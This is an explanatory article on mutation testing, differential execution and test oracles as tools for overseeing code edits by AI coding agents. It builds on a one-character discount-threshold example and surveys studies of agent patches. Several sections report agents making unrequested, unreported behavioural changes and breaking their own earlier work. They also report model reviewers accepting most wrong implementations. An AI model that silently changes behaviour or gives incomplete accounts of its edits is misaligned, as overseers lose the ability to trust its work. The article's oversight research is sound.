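# Mutation testing and differential execution for overseeing AI-written code changes

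## What a test suite can miss in a code edit

Mutation testing, property-based testing, differential execution and semantic-equivalence checking are ways to find out how a code change affects a program's behaviour. In mutation testing, an engineer plants small faults in the code to see whether the existing tests fail. Property-based testing takes a rule that should hold for every valid input and checks it on many machine-generated inputs. In differential execution, a tool runs the program from before and after the change on the same inputs and compares the results. Semantic-equivalence checking aims at a stronger conclusion, that no input in some stated set makes the two versions behave differently. All four techniques are older than AI coding agents (systems built on language models that edit code and run commands with little supervision), but agents have given people a new reason to care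 about them.

The reason is the volume of code that agents now help produce. GitHub's *Octoverse* (2026), the code-hosting site's yearly report, announced new highs in commits and pushes as developers build with agents. More than 40% of the site's pull requests (sets of changes submitted for review) began with an agent's draft in September 2026, up from 17% in March, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that went into production at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and that the typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Engineers' reading speed probably did not rise as much. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, warn that agents can do more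 than users are able to follow and evaluate.

In AI safety, *scalable oversight* refers to methods that let a weaker or slower supervisor judge a more capable system's work. The supervisor might be a person, or a smaller model that the person has more reason to trust. Code is well suited to this because anyone can run a program. A supervisor who could not have written an edit and cannot fully follow it may still understand the statement "this customer used to pay 90 and now pays 100".

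### Edits, tests and coverage

An *edit*, also called a patch, diff or pull request, is a set of changes to a code base submitted together. The *old version* and the *new version* are the program just before and just after the edit.

A test is a short piece of code that calls the program on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected answer. A *test suite* is a set of tests. Each test passes or fails if it builds, but an edit can prevent that. For example, if an edit renames a function, older tests that use the old name may not start. A *regression* is behaviour that was right in the old version and is wrong in the new one. Developers keep *regression tests* and rerun them after every edit to catch regressions.

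*Coverage* measures how much of the program the suite runs. By the usual definitions, given in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues, 2026), full statement coverage means that each statement runs in at least one test. Full branch coverage means that each decision comes out true in at least one test and false in at least one test.

Neither definition depends on whether the answers were right. Three Google engineers, Arguelles, Ivanković and Bender (2020), make this point while defending coverage as a useful number (under Google's guideline, 60% is acceptable and 90% is exemplary). They describe two ways missing tests can let bad code through. A coverage report makes it easy to see a path that no test runs, but coverage analysis is of little or no help when the tests run the code and skip an edge case within it.

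### A one-character edit

The Python function below contains such an edge case. A shop gives its members 10% off when they spend 100 or more. Amounts are whole numbers, and `//` divides and rounds down.

```python
def price(total, member):
    if member and total >= 100:
        return total - total // 10
    return total
```

Someone asks an AI agent to tidy a function. The agent changes `total >= 100` to `total > 100`, and all three tests in the suite still pass.

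| Call | Old version | New version | In the suite? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `price(150, True)` | 135 | 135 | yes |
| `price(50, True)` | 50 | 50 | yes |
| `price(150, False)` | 150 | 150 | yes |
| `price(100, True)` | 90 | 100 | no |

A member who spends exactly 100 now pays 100 instead of 90. Yet the three tests execute every statement and take both outcomes of the `if`. They also satisfy modified condition/decision coverage, a stricter criterion that aviation software has to meet. It requires tests to show that each half of the condition can change the outcome by itself. A coverage tool would report a perfect score both before and after the edit.

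The tests would pass with the discount threshold set to any whole number from 51 to 150. That makes a hundred different programs, including the agent's version, which uses 101. If totals run from 0 to 10,000, there are 20,002 possible inputs, and the original and the agent's version disagree on exactly one, where the total is 100. The change could still affect many purchases, because customers add small items to their baskets to reach a discount, which could easily make 100 one of the shop's most common totals.

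Edsger Dijkstra said that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. Hillel Wayne notes in *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* that Dijkstra knew of exceptions. If a function has finitely many inputs, a tester can try them all. A tester can also divide the inputs into classes, prove that the function is right for a whole class whenever it is right for one member, and then test one member of each. Whoever wrote the three tests for `price` was probably relying on an informal version of the second method, with 150 standing for all large totals and 50 for all small ones. The agent moved the boundary between those classes, so that reasoning no longer holds.

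Evidence is mixed on how well coverage predicts whether a test suite will find bugs. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) calls coverage a weak proxy for fault detection, citing an older study by Inozemtseva and Holmes that found no strong correlation between coverage and effectiveness among suites of the same size. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) revisited the question in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, using over 100,000 tests that 11 language models wrote for 318 Java methods with known real bugs. The models saw either the buggy or the repaired code. Some coverage measures helped compare one model's tests with another's when the models saw repaired code and the aim was to guard against later mistakes, but coverage was not a reliable guide when they saw buggy code and had to expose the bug.

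So the source of the tests matters a good deal when reviewing an edit. A suite that people wrote against a trusted old version is closer to the favourable case, while tests that an agent writes by looking at its own new code are in the unfavourable one.

### Silent behavioural change

The `price` edit is a *silent behavioural change*, meaning a change in the program's behaviour that nobody requested or reported and that no existing test detects. If the agent had written "members must now spend more than 100" in its summary, the change would still have been unrequested, but it would not have been silent, and a reviewer could have quickly rejected it.

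Edits can also go wrong in ways other than silent changes. If the agent had misspelled `member` inside the function, every call would have crashed and every test would have failed. If it had given up and left the function untidy, the person who asked could have seen that it had failed the task by looking at the code. An *omission* is behaviour that the edit should have added or changed but did not. Unlike a silent change, it may leave no difference between the old and new versions for someone to find. If the shop had asked for a larger discount above 500 and the agent had forgotten it, the two versions would agree on every total above 500, and comparing them would not reveal the mistake.

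Sun and colleagues turned the idea into a mechanical check. One part of their benchmark, SilentSwap, contains software projects in which they planted changes to documented behaviour, five per project. They kept a change only if the project's existing test suite passed both before and after it, while a test written specially for that behaviour passed before and failed after. For `price`, the special test would be `price(100, True) == 90`. One planted change replaces exact matching with a measure of similar meaning in a program that scores answers, so the program still prints a score but the score has a different meaning. SilentSwap is narrower than the definition above because it counts only changes to documented behaviour, which excludes the `price` example, where nobody wrote down the rule.

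A program's behaviour can also change when nobody edits its code, because the software it depends on has been updated. *Accepted but Wrong* (2026), a study of how language models repair programs after such updates, separates loud breakages, where a removed function raises an error, from quiet ones, where every call succeeds but the result is different. For example, a value that used to print as `Priority.HIGH` now prints as 3, or a built-in sum becomes more accurate and no longer matches the totals already stored in a ledger. The paper also cites earlier work in which agents noticed plausible wrong values far less often than explicit errors.

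### Deciding which output is right

Suppose someone does try `price(100, True)` on the new version and gets 100. To tell whether that is wrong, they need an *oracle*, a way of deciding whether a test's output is correct. Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, divide a test into an input, a program, an output and an oracle, and note that only the oracle is usually hard to set up. For most real programs, nobody knows the right answers in advance, and working them out by hand takes a lot of effort. Testers call this the *oracle problem*. Three oracles matter most for judging edits, and they don't all give the same verdict on `price`.

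The easiest test oracle to apply is checking whether the program crashes. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, call this kind of oracle implicit because it requires no knowledge of what the program is for. It works on nearly every program, but it would not flag an output of 100, or even minus 7, as wrong, because returning either number does not crash the program.

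The old version is a much more precise oracle. It returns 90, so 100 is wrong. Running the old code also gives an expected answer for any input. Barr and colleagues observe that regression testing rests on the implicit assumption that the previous version can serve as an oracle. That assumption fails when the old version had a bug, because its answers preserve the bug, or when somebody wanted the behaviour to change, because its answers are out of date.

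Barr and colleagues write the correction for changed requirements as a rule with two cases. Let D_old be the oracle for the old version and ΔD the part that the new requirements replace. Then, for an input x,

D_new(x) = ΔD(x) if the new requirements cover x, and D_new(x) = D_old(x) otherwise.

When the request is to tidy the function, the new requirements cover no inputs, so the old version's output is correct for every input and the agent's edit is a regression. If the shop had instead asked for the discount to start *above* 100, the new requirements would cover the input (100, True), and the same edit would be correct. The code, the tests and the difference between the versions are identical in both cases, and only the request differs.

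The remaining oracle is the intended behaviour, which is the one everybody wants, but it often exists only in someone's head. Barr and colleagues treat the human as the final source when no automatic oracle is adequate, because people know informal expectations and norms that were never written down. The old code is good but not conclusive evidence of what the shop intended. Perhaps the sign in the window reads "over 100", the function was wrong for years, and the agent repaired it by accident. Small unwritten rules can matter a lot. In another part of their benchmark, Sun and colleagues delete conditions from task documents, and in their illustration the missing rule, about how to score unanswered questions, is enough to reverse a ranking of models. Mughal and Bilal reviewed 83 studies of oracles that involve language models and found that just over half reach a verdict without a specification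 of the intended behaviour.

A test with a good input can still miss a fault if its oracle, the check on the output, is weak. Hamidi and colleagues had five language models write solutions to Python exercises, found the faulty ones by comparing outputs with a reference solution, and kept the hardest faults, 6,066 in all. A model then wrote tests for each faulty program, and the researchers drew suites from those tests until each suite matched the branch coverage of the whole pool. On average these suites *triggered* 38.9% of the faults, meaning that some test ran an input on which the faulty and correct programs differ. They *detected* only 1–2%, because the tests' expected outputs did not expose the error. The researchers deliberately excluded easy faults, so these percentages do not describe ordinary bugs. Still, the gap between 39% and 2% comes mostly from the expected outputs rather than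 the inputs. A test that calls `price(100, True)` and expects 100 has the same problem. *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) records separately who proposes a test's input and who determines its expected output, and this result is a good argument for doing so.

Test-generating tools can make the same mistake by design, because many of them keep a new test only if it passes on the current code. If such a tool ran just after the agent's edit, it would keep `price(100, True) == 100` and discard `price(100, True) == 90`, and the suite would then fail any later edit that restored the correct price. Harman, O'Hearn and Sengupta (2025), in *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing*, call this the Regression Only Trap. They distinguish a *hardening test*, which passes now and guards against later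 edits, from a *catching test*, which exposes a fault in the edit under review. A catching test for a regression passes on the old version and fails on the new one. If `price(100, True) == 90` had been written before the edit, it would have been a hardening test that later caught the fault. The same test written just after the edit is a catching test, and it is useful only if the tool or the reviewer keeps it even though it fails.

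## How often AI-written edits change behaviour unnoticed

Researchers use different measures of how often AI-written edits change behaviour unnoticed. Some count edits that behave differently from a human developer's solution to the same task. Others count parts of an edit that can be removed without making any test fail, or previously passing tests that fail after the edit. An edit can be counted under any of these measures and still be correct.

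The pricing function shows why. Suppose the shop wants members to get 20% off totals of 500 or more, and a developer and an agent each write the change. The agent also turns `total >= 100` into `total > 100`, so its version behaves *differently from the developer's* at a total of 100. The altered comparison is *unneeded by the tests*, because they would all still pass if the old one were restored. It is also *wrong*, because it removes the discount at a total of 100, which the shop didn't ask for.

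Suppose the developer's version raises an error for a negative total and the agent's version returns the total unchanged. The two versions behave differently, but neither is wrong unless the shop has a rule about negative totals. Or suppose both versions check for negative totals and no test covers the check. The tests would still pass if the check were removed, but the shop may well want to keep it.

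### Comparing AI patches with developers' patches

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, looked for differences of this kind in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from Python projects. In each task, an AI tool receives the issue text and the code from before a human developer fixed the issue. The tool's patch counts as a success if it passes the tests in the test files that the developer changed as part of the fix. The benchmark does not run the project's other tests.

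Three tools of the time, CodeStory, Learn-by-interact and OpenHands, had produced 877 successful patches in total. When Wang and colleagues ran the projects' full test suites on these patches, 7.8% failed a test that the developer's patch passed. Those patches were wrong, and running more of the existing tests would have caught them.

To find differences that no existing test covers, the researchers built a tool called PatchDiff. It works in four steps:

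1. PatchDiff runs the project's tests and records the chain of function calls that leads from each test to code that either patch changed. The first function outside the test files in each chain becomes a target. Developers already test these functions directly, so they probably have expectations about them.
2. It keeps at most ten targets, preferring those with the shortest path to the changed code.
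3. For each target, it gives a language model both patches, the surrounding code and example calls, and asks for tests that pass under one patch and fail under the other. The model gets two rounds to repair tests that fail under both.
4. It runs each promising test 20 times on each patch, and keeps the test if it passes every time on one patch and fails at least once on the other. This is a loose rule, since one failure in 20 is enough.

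PatchDiff found a behavioural difference for 29.6% of the successful patches, even though it used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, to write the tests. About 83% of the differing patches had passed the full developer test suite.

One of them was a patch to SymPy, a Python library for algebra. A user had reported that creating the point (1, 2) with automatic evaluation switched off crashed with the message "Imaginary coordinates are not permitted", even though both coordinates are real. With evaluation off, the function that extracts a number's imaginary part returned something that Python treats as true, whatever the number. CodeStory's patch skipped the check whenever evaluation was off, while the developer kept the check and repaired the comparison inside it.

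| Point, with evaluation off | Old version | AI patch | Developer's patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | error (the reported bug) | creates the point | creates the point |
| (*i*, 1) | error | creates the point | error |

The AI patch fixes the reported crash, but it also accepts the points that the check was meant to reject. PatchDiff's test exposes the fault by creating the point (*i*, 1). A reviewer could also have found it by running the old version on that input and comparing the results, although comparing the versions would also have shown the intended change for (1, 2).

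Wang and colleagues examined 77 of the differing patches by hand. They found 22 certainly wrong (28.6%) and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51 because the issue did not specify the correct behaviour. For instance, an AI patch and the developer's patch to the plotting library Matplotlib both stopped a crash when a user saved a figure. After reloading, the figure's drawing surface was missing with the AI patch but available with the developer's, and nothing in the issue indicated which the user wanted. The true share of wrong patches in this sample is therefore between 29% and 95%. The researchers estimated that 11% of all the successful patches were wrong, counting only the certain cases and the patches that failed developers' tests.

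In 47% of the sample, the AI tool and the developer made the same change in different ways. The AI patch changed something extra in 27% and left something out in 5%. Half of the 22 wrong patches were regressions like the SymPy one.

### Removing an edit one block at a time

The models behind those patches are now old. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) examines 7,660 successful patches from 18 more recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, all running in GitHub's Copilot command-line agent. 6,728 of the patches solve SWE-bench Verified tasks, and the other 932 solve tasks from DeepSWE, a set of 113 longer tasks in five programming languages.

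The researchers split each patch into blocks of neighbouring changed lines. They reverted one block at a time, left the rest of the patch in place, and reran the task's tests. If the tests still passed, the block counted as unneeded. The agent's `>` in `price` would be such a block. On SWE-bench Verified, 11% of the code blocks in an average patch were unneeded.

Goel and colleagues tested whether the unneeded blocks changed the code's behaviour. For 3,559 of the blocks, GPT-6.1 Sol wrote short scripts that call the affected code and print the results. The researchers ran the scripts on the agent's patch, on the same patch without the block, and on the developer's patch. Removing the block changed the output in 89% of cases. On a smaller sample that both models judged, Claude Opus 5.5 found a change in 81% of cases and GPT-6.1 Sol in 89%. The output of the developer's patch gave some indication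 of whether anyone wanted the change.

| Result of running the scripts | Share of the 3,559 blocks |
|---|---|
| The developer's patch behaves like the agent's patch *without* the block | 44.6% |
| The developer's patch behaves like the agent's patch *with* the block | 35.5% |
| Mixed results, or the developer's patch matches neither | 8.5% |
| No difference found | 11.5% |

The blocks in the top row are the closest match to silent behavioural changes. These 1,586 blocks make up about a tenth of all the code blocks in the SWE-bench Verified patches. Some could still be sensible choices that the developer never considered, and agents may have described others in their summaries.

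The 35.5% in the second row are blocks that the developer's solution supports but the tests don't check. The fact that tests pass without a block is therefore a poor reason to delete it. When the researchers automatically removed blocks that neither the agent's own tests nor the project's existing tests needed, 11% of the trimmed patches no longer solved their task.

Developers' patches also contained unneeded code blocks, an average of 14% per patch when judged by the task tests alone, which is slightly more than for agents. Of the unneeded developer blocks that the researchers probed, 84% changed behaviour. The per-patch averages give every patch equal weight, including patches with a single code block, which can't be unneeded by this method. Pooling all the blocks gives a higher unneeded share, 26% for agents and 33% for developers.

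The comparison reverses under a stricter oracle, which also counts a block as needed if it makes the same behavioural change as the developer's patch. On average, 7.5% of the blocks in an agent's patch are then unneeded, compared with 3% in a developer's. However, this oracle favours developers, because any developer's block that changes behaviour matches the developer's own patch and so automatically counts as needed. When Goel and colleagues counted every behavioural change as needed, whoever made it, agents did better by 0.8 percentage points. None of these comparisons shows whether agents make more unwanted changes than people do, because nobody judged the developers' changes independently.

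More capable models did not reliably leave fewer unneeded blocks. On SWE-bench Verified, a model's success rate had almost no correlation with the share of its code that the tests needed. On DeepSWE, the models that solved more tasks left more unneeded code. Models caught some of it when asked to justify every block of a finished patch, usually their own, and drop the blocks they could not justify. They dropped 40.5% of the blocks in the table's top row. The size of a patch is a poor warning sign. Agents changed over twice as many lines as developers, but most of the extra edits on SWE-bench Verified were tests, which did fairly well in a mutation experiment.

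### Regressions over a series of requests

SWE-bench Verified starts every task from code that people wrote and reviewed, but in everyday use an agent often builds on its own earlier work. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, tested ten models on 280 *chains*, each a series of 20 requests based on the real history of a Python project. The agent received each request in a fresh conversation and worked on whatever code the previous request had left. After every request, hidden tests checked both the new behaviour and everything earlier requests had established, and the agent never learned the results.

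At the end of a chain, the code passed every test in 51% of attempts on average. Claude Opus 5.5, the best model, broke a previously passing test on at least one request in 23% of its attempts, and Kimi K3, the worst on this measure, did so in 43%. If the breakages were spread evenly, they would occur in between one and three of every hundred requests. Breakages this rare are easy to miss when reviewing a single edit, but agents now make many edits.

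The first failure in a chain is especially informative because it happens on code that has passed every test so far. Regressions were the most common kind of first failure for every model, at 37–55% of the total. Missed requirements and wrong logic each accounted for about 11% across all models. These percentages are rough because a language model assigned the labels, and when Cuadron and Gupta compared two such judges on earlier runs, the judges' labels matched only 55% of the time.

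The agents mostly broke their own earlier work. A previously passing test failed in 1,251 of the regressions, and in 1,111 of those the test came from an earlier request in the same chain. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol was asked to make a project's decorators (wrappers that modify a function) work together. It searched the project's history for behaviour to preserve, found that the decorators were brand new, and concluded that it could redesign them. It had written them itself for an earlier request, in a conversation it could no longer see, and two tests from that request then failed.

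Few of these mistakes were discovered later. Only 14–33% of the tests that failed during a chain ever passed again. Reviews by other models would not have helped much. When the researchers asked the ten models whether finished implementations were correct, seven accepted 77–95% of the wrong ones. The other three were stricter but rejected 41–58% of the correct ones. Agents did better with outside information. Telling an agent only that verification had failed, and giving it one attempt at a repair, raised the average share of successful chains from 51% to 59%.

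BOBA's regressions are stronger evidence of a mistake than a difference from someone else's patch, because they fail tests that the project's developers wrote and that the developers' own code passes at every step. However, a second model reran the suspicious cases and attributed 795 of the 4,787 failures of all kinds to faulty tests, usually because the test demanded more than the request had specified. The regression count also misses any change in behaviour that no hidden test covers.

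### Preserving behaviour on request

Refactoring, as in the request to tidy `price`, means changing how code is written without changing what it does, so the old version is the right oracle. *FrontierRefactor* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested six frontier models on 60 refactoring tasks that required making existing code faster while preserving its behaviour. The code ranged from single functions to whole projects. Half the tasks called for editing the code in place and half for translating it into Rust or Go. Hidden checks compared return values, errors, printed output and exit codes with those of the old version, and a single mismatch meant failure.

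Each model tried each task three times, for a total of 1,080 runs. The new code passed every behaviour check in 774 of them, or 72%. The rate was 86.5% for edits in place and 57.0% for translations. Across models, it ranged from 57% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 80% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Some failures were very narrow. One rewrite of a Python package for network addresses passed 1,564 of 1,567 checks but got some obscure rules about subnet masks wrong.

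Any difference in behaviour is an error here, because the task forbids it, but not every error would go unnoticed. A translation that crashes on every input counts as a failure just as one that mishandles a rare case does, and only the second would be likely to get past a reviewer. The 72% could also be too high. A typical task has 57 checks, so some of the passing runs may have changed behaviour that the checks don't cover. Goel and colleagues note that this can happen when AI refactorings pass their existing tests.

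### Comparisons with human pull requests

Some studies of real pull requests suggest that agents break code no more often than people do. *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers* (Ferdous, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compared pull requests from five coding agents with human ones in popular Python projects. It looked for *breaking changes*, which are changes to a program's interface that could stop other code from working with it, such as removing a function or renaming a parameter. The study's tool flagged 3.45% of the file changes by agents and 7.40% of those by humans.

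The result depended on the type of work. Agents had lower rates when adding features or fixing bugs, but higher rates in maintenance:

| Type of work | Agents | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| New features | 2.89% | 7.74% |
| Bug fixes | 2.69% | 5.32% |
| Refactoring | 6.72% | 4.36% |
| Chores (routine upkeep) | 9.35% | 4.95% |

The figures for refactoring are the most worrying, because people who ask for a refactoring usually expect everything to keep working. But the tool examines only the structure of the code. It would flag a deliberately renamed parameter, and it would miss the `price` edit, because changing `>=` to `>` leaves the interface unchanged. Ferdous and colleagues also cite an analysis less favourable to agents, in which the code-review company CodeRabbit examined 470 pull requests and found 1.7 times as many issues in AI-written code as in human code.

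*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) compared how often 2,275 pull requests by agents and 2,275 by humans introduced bugs that were discovered later. Maintainers had merged all of them into Python projects. Agents' pull requests introduced such bugs about as often as human ones, or less often, and most of the differences were not statistically significant.

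This is good evidence that the agents' edits that people accepted in 2025 were not unusually buggy, but weaker evidence about agents' edits in general. Maintainers had already filtered the sample, and they rejected more of the agents' work than of humans'. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues estimate merge rates from 43% for Devin to 84% for Claude Code, while maintainers merged about 85% of human pull requests. Agents also worked mostly on repetitive, well-defined tasks. The data end in November 2025, before most of the models in the other 2026 studies existed. The count also includes only bugs that somebody noticed, so if no customer complained about paying 100 instead of 90, the `price` edit would count as free of defects.

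## Mutation testing

The three tests for `price` don't catch the agent's change. Mutation testing can reveal such a gap before anyone makes a bad edit. It plants one small fault in a copy of the program and runs the tests on that copy. If every test passes, the tests would also fail to catch the same mistake made by a person or an agent.

Testers call each faulty copy a *mutant*. A suite *kills* a mutant when at least one test that passed on the original program fails on the mutant. A mutant that no test kills *survives*. The procedure has five steps:

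1. An engineer picks *mutation operators*, which are rules for making one small change, such as swapping a comparison for a similar one or altering a constant.
2. The tool applies each rule wherever it fits in the code and makes a separate mutant each time.
3. It runs the suite on the original program to see which tests pass, and then on every mutant.
4. It counts the kills.
5. The engineer inspects the survivors. Each one either points to a missing test or turns out to behave like the original.

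Here are seven mutants of the old version of `price`:

| Change | Result with the three tests | After adding `price(100, True) == 90` |
|---|---|---|
| `>=` to `>` | survives | killed |
| `and` to `or` | killed: `price(50, True)` gives 45 | killed |
| `100` to `101` | survives | killed |
| `-` to `+` | killed: `price(150, True)` gives 165 | killed |
| `// 10` to `// 11` | killed: `price(150, True)` gives 137 | killed |
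| last line to `return 0` | killed: `price(50, True)` gives 0 | killed |
| `>= 100` to `> 99` | survives | survives |

No test can kill the last mutant, because no whole number lies between 99 and 100. It is an *equivalent mutant*, meaning that it behaves exactly like the original. The *mutation score* leaves such mutants out:

mutation score = killed mutants / (all mutants − equivalent mutants) = 4 / (7 − 1) = 67%

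The two other surviving mutants both start the discount at 101, and the first is identical to the agent's edit. Adding the test `price(100, True) == 90` kills both and raises the mutation score to 100%. If an engineer had run mutation testing and added this test a week earlier, it would have caught the agent's edit. A coverage report could not have shown that the test was missing, because coverage was already 100%.

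No general procedure can identify all equivalent mutants. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) reports that typically 10–15% of the mutants produced by rule-based tools are equivalent. If the engineer doesn't recognise that the mutant above is equivalent, the score appears to be 57% before the new test and 86% after it, and the engineer may waste time looking for a test that can't exist. Equivalence also depends on the allowed inputs. If the shop began charging fractional amounts, the mutant would discount a total of 99.50 but the original would not.

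### Mutating the wrong version

A mutation score measures the tests, not whether the program is correct. Suppose someone runs the procedure after the agent's edit, when the condition is `total > 100`, and makes the corresponding seven mutants. The three tests again kill four out of six, so the correct and incorrect programs both score 67%.

This time, changing `>` to `>=` restores the correct program, and the tool lists that mutant as an undetected fault. If a person or an agent kills it with an expected value copied from the new version, they write the wrong test from the Regression Only Trap, `price(100, True) == 100`. That test raises the score to 83%, and adding `price(101, True) == 91` raises it to 100%, so a suite that requires the wrong behavior can get a perfect score. The correct test, `price(100, True) == 90`, doesn't raise the score because it fails on the unmutated program.

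It is safer to mutate the old version before the agent starts work, or to take expected values from a source other than the new code. (A reviewer can also treat the agent's edit as one more mutant of the old version.) Neither precaution helps much with omissions, because mutation operators can only alter code that exists. The four-test suite scores 100% without testing any total above 500, so it would not reveal a forgotten discount for those totals.

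### Why small artificial faults might matter

Real bugs are often bigger and stranger than a swapped comparison, so the case for mutation testing rests on two hypotheses from its early years.

Budd, DeMillo and colleagues, in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, start from the problem that a finite set of test inputs, D, can't normally show that a program P computes the intended function f. They look for a set D that satisfies a weaker condition:

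if P is not pathological, and P(x) = f(x) for every x in D, then P computes f.

"Not pathological" means that a competent programmer who understood the task well wrote P. Under the *competent programmer hypothesis*, if such a program is wrong, it is "close" to a correct one. If the hypothesis holds, testers only have to rule out the wrong programs close to P, and mutants are a sample of those.

The *coupling effect* extends the argument to larger mistakes. In *Hints on Test Data Selection*, DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward (1978) observed that tests which uncover simple errors often uncover much more complex ones too. For instance, the test at 100, which kills a one-character mutant, would also catch a complete rewrite of `price` that looked up discounts in a table and put 100 in the wrong row.

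Evidence from human programmers gives both ideas moderate support. Andrews (2005) used programs with large pools of tests and known faults, and found that generated mutants resembled real faults, while hand-planted faults seemed harder to detect than real ones. In *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) studied both developer-written and automatically generated test suites. Suites that detected more mutants also tended to detect more real faults, and coverage did not explain the correlation.

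Individual mutants are a much poorer match for real faults. *How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults* compared 32,002 mutants with 144 real faults by how many tests failed and why. Only 9.92% of the mutants were strongly coupled to a real fault. Larger suites also tend to kill more mutants and find more bugs simply because they contain more tests. Leith (2026), in *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests*, cites work showing that the correlation between mutation score and bugs found becomes weak among suites of the same size, although the highest-scoring suites still do better than their peers. A score is therefore more useful for ranking similar suites than for grading a single one. Nobody has established what a score of 67% implies about how many bugs a suite will miss.

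### Mistakes made by AI

Current agents are probably competent enough for the first hypothesis, at least on tasks like those in SWE-bench Verified, where the best model that Goel and colleagues tested solved 89%. It is more doubtful that they meet the requirement to understand the task well. A boundary error leaves a program close to the correct one, but an agent that misreads a request, or can't see the conversation in which someone explained it, may write a tidy program that is far from the correct one.

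Hamidi and colleagues conclude that mutants do not couple with language models' faults. In their experiment, suites chosen to reach the highest available mutation score triggered 32.2% of the faults, compared with 32.9% for suites chosen by statement coverage and 38.9% for branch coverage. The extra work of mutation testing therefore triggered no more faults on average, although it helped on one of the four sets of exercises.

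Excluding easy faults makes the general conclusion less certain. The researchers removed 43,272 of the 73,785 faulty programs this way, then kept only the hardest remaining fault for each model and exercise. Ordinary tests tend to expose faults that are coupled to simple mutants, so this filter probably removed most of the coupled faults. Half of all the programs the models wrote also came from deliberately ambiguous or incomplete task descriptions. A model or person working from such a description lacks the understanding that Budd and colleagues assume.

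Coupling probably still holds for many slips, such as the one in `price`, but fails more often for misunderstandings. If so, mutation testing is still useful for finding weak spots in a test suite, but a high score is poor evidence that the suite can catch whatever an agent gets wrong.

### Mutants written by language models

Mutation operators such as "change `>=` to `>`" are applied without regard to what a program is for. As a result, according to Meta's account of adopting the method, rule-based tools make huge numbers of mutants, many of them unrealistic or equivalent. Running the tests on all of them takes a lot of computation, and engineers can end up writing tests for faults that don't matter.

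A language model can instead write a few mutants that look like plausible bugs. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation (2026)* tested a system called SMART on collections of real bugs. In its best versions, more than 72% of the mutants were coupled to a real bug, meaning that at least one test that exposed the bug also killed the mutant. This definition is looser than the one used for the 9.92% figure above, so the two numbers can't be compared directly.

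Meta's system, ACH (Automated Compliance Hardener), uses model-written mutants to produce new tests. It starts from a plain-text description of a concern. In the late-2024 trial that Foster and colleagues report, the concern was privacy and the descriptions came from earlier faults. A model, Llama 3.1 70B, rewrites part of a program to introduce a similar fault. ACH keeps the mutant only if it builds and passes all the existing tests, so every mutant it keeps is either equivalent to the original or contains a fault that the current tests would miss. The model then judges whether the mutant and the original always behave the same. If they seem to differ, it writes a test that should pass on the original and fail on the mutant, and ACH runs the test to confirm this.

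ACH used 10,795 Kotlin classes (units of code in Android apps) to make 9,095 mutants that built and passed the existing tests. A quarter were identical to the original code. 4,660 remained after the equivalence check, and ACH produced 571 tests. Of these, 277 ran no lines that the existing tests didn't already run, so a tool that selected tests by line coverage would have discarded them, even though each caught a fault that no existing test caught.

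Of 381 mutants examined by hand, 137 were equivalent. When the model's equivalence check labelled a mutant equivalent, it was right 79% of the time, but it found only 47% of the equivalent mutants. Many of those it missed differed from the original code only by an added comment marking a bug. Deleting the added comments and discarding identical copies before the check raised the two figures to 95% and 96%. Engineers never had to deal with equivalent mutants in any case, because ACH shows them only tests that kill a mutant.

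Engineers from Messenger and WhatsApp reviewed 191 of the tests and accepted 140, or 73%. Messenger's engineers accepted 90 of 100 tests, half of which the researchers had screened beforehand, and WhatsApp's accepted 50 of 91. Reviewers judged only 36% of the tests to be possibly or definitely related to privacy. They accepted many of the others because the tests covered new code or a tricky corner case, and they tended to reject tests of trivial code. Engineers thought most of the tests were worth keeping, but this is weaker evidence than a count of the real bugs that the tests later stopped.

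ACH generates hardening tests using a prompt that describes the current code as correct, so the tests may preserve a privacy fault that is already there. Harman and colleagues therefore describe ACH as protection against future bugs.

### Agents' tests for their own patches

Agents now write many of the tests for their own code, and mutation testing is one way to judge those tests. Goel and colleagues planted 1,962 mutants in code that agents had changed while solving 271 SWE-bench Verified tasks, then measured how many mutants different sets of tests killed. The table also gives separate rates for the needed and unneeded blocks described in the previous section.

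| Tests | All mutants killed | In needed blocks | In unneeded blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing tests in the files the agent edited | 45.6% | not reported | not reported |
| Tests the agent added or changed | 68.1% | 73.2% | 31.2% |
| The benchmark's task tests | 77.1% | 83.4% | 31.2% |

The agents' tests clearly added protection. Taken as a whole, the test files that the agents left killed 79.7% of the mutants, about the same as the benchmark's tests. The agents' tests also killed 102 mutants that the benchmark's tests missed. The existing tests killed 45.6%, but comparing against that figure overstates the agents' improvement, because it covers only the test files that the agents edited, and people wrote those tests before the patched code existed.

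The last column matters most for silent changes, because most unneeded blocks alter the program's behaviour and the tests are weakest on these blocks. Part of this weakness follows from the definition, since a block counts as unneeded only if the task tests pass without it. The agents' tests played no part in that definition, but they were also weak there, killing only 31.2% of the mutants. Across all the blocks, altered constants, such as a discount threshold changed from 100 to 101, were the hardest mutants for the benchmark's tests to kill. The tests killed 66.3% of them, compared with 81.5% of altered comparisons.

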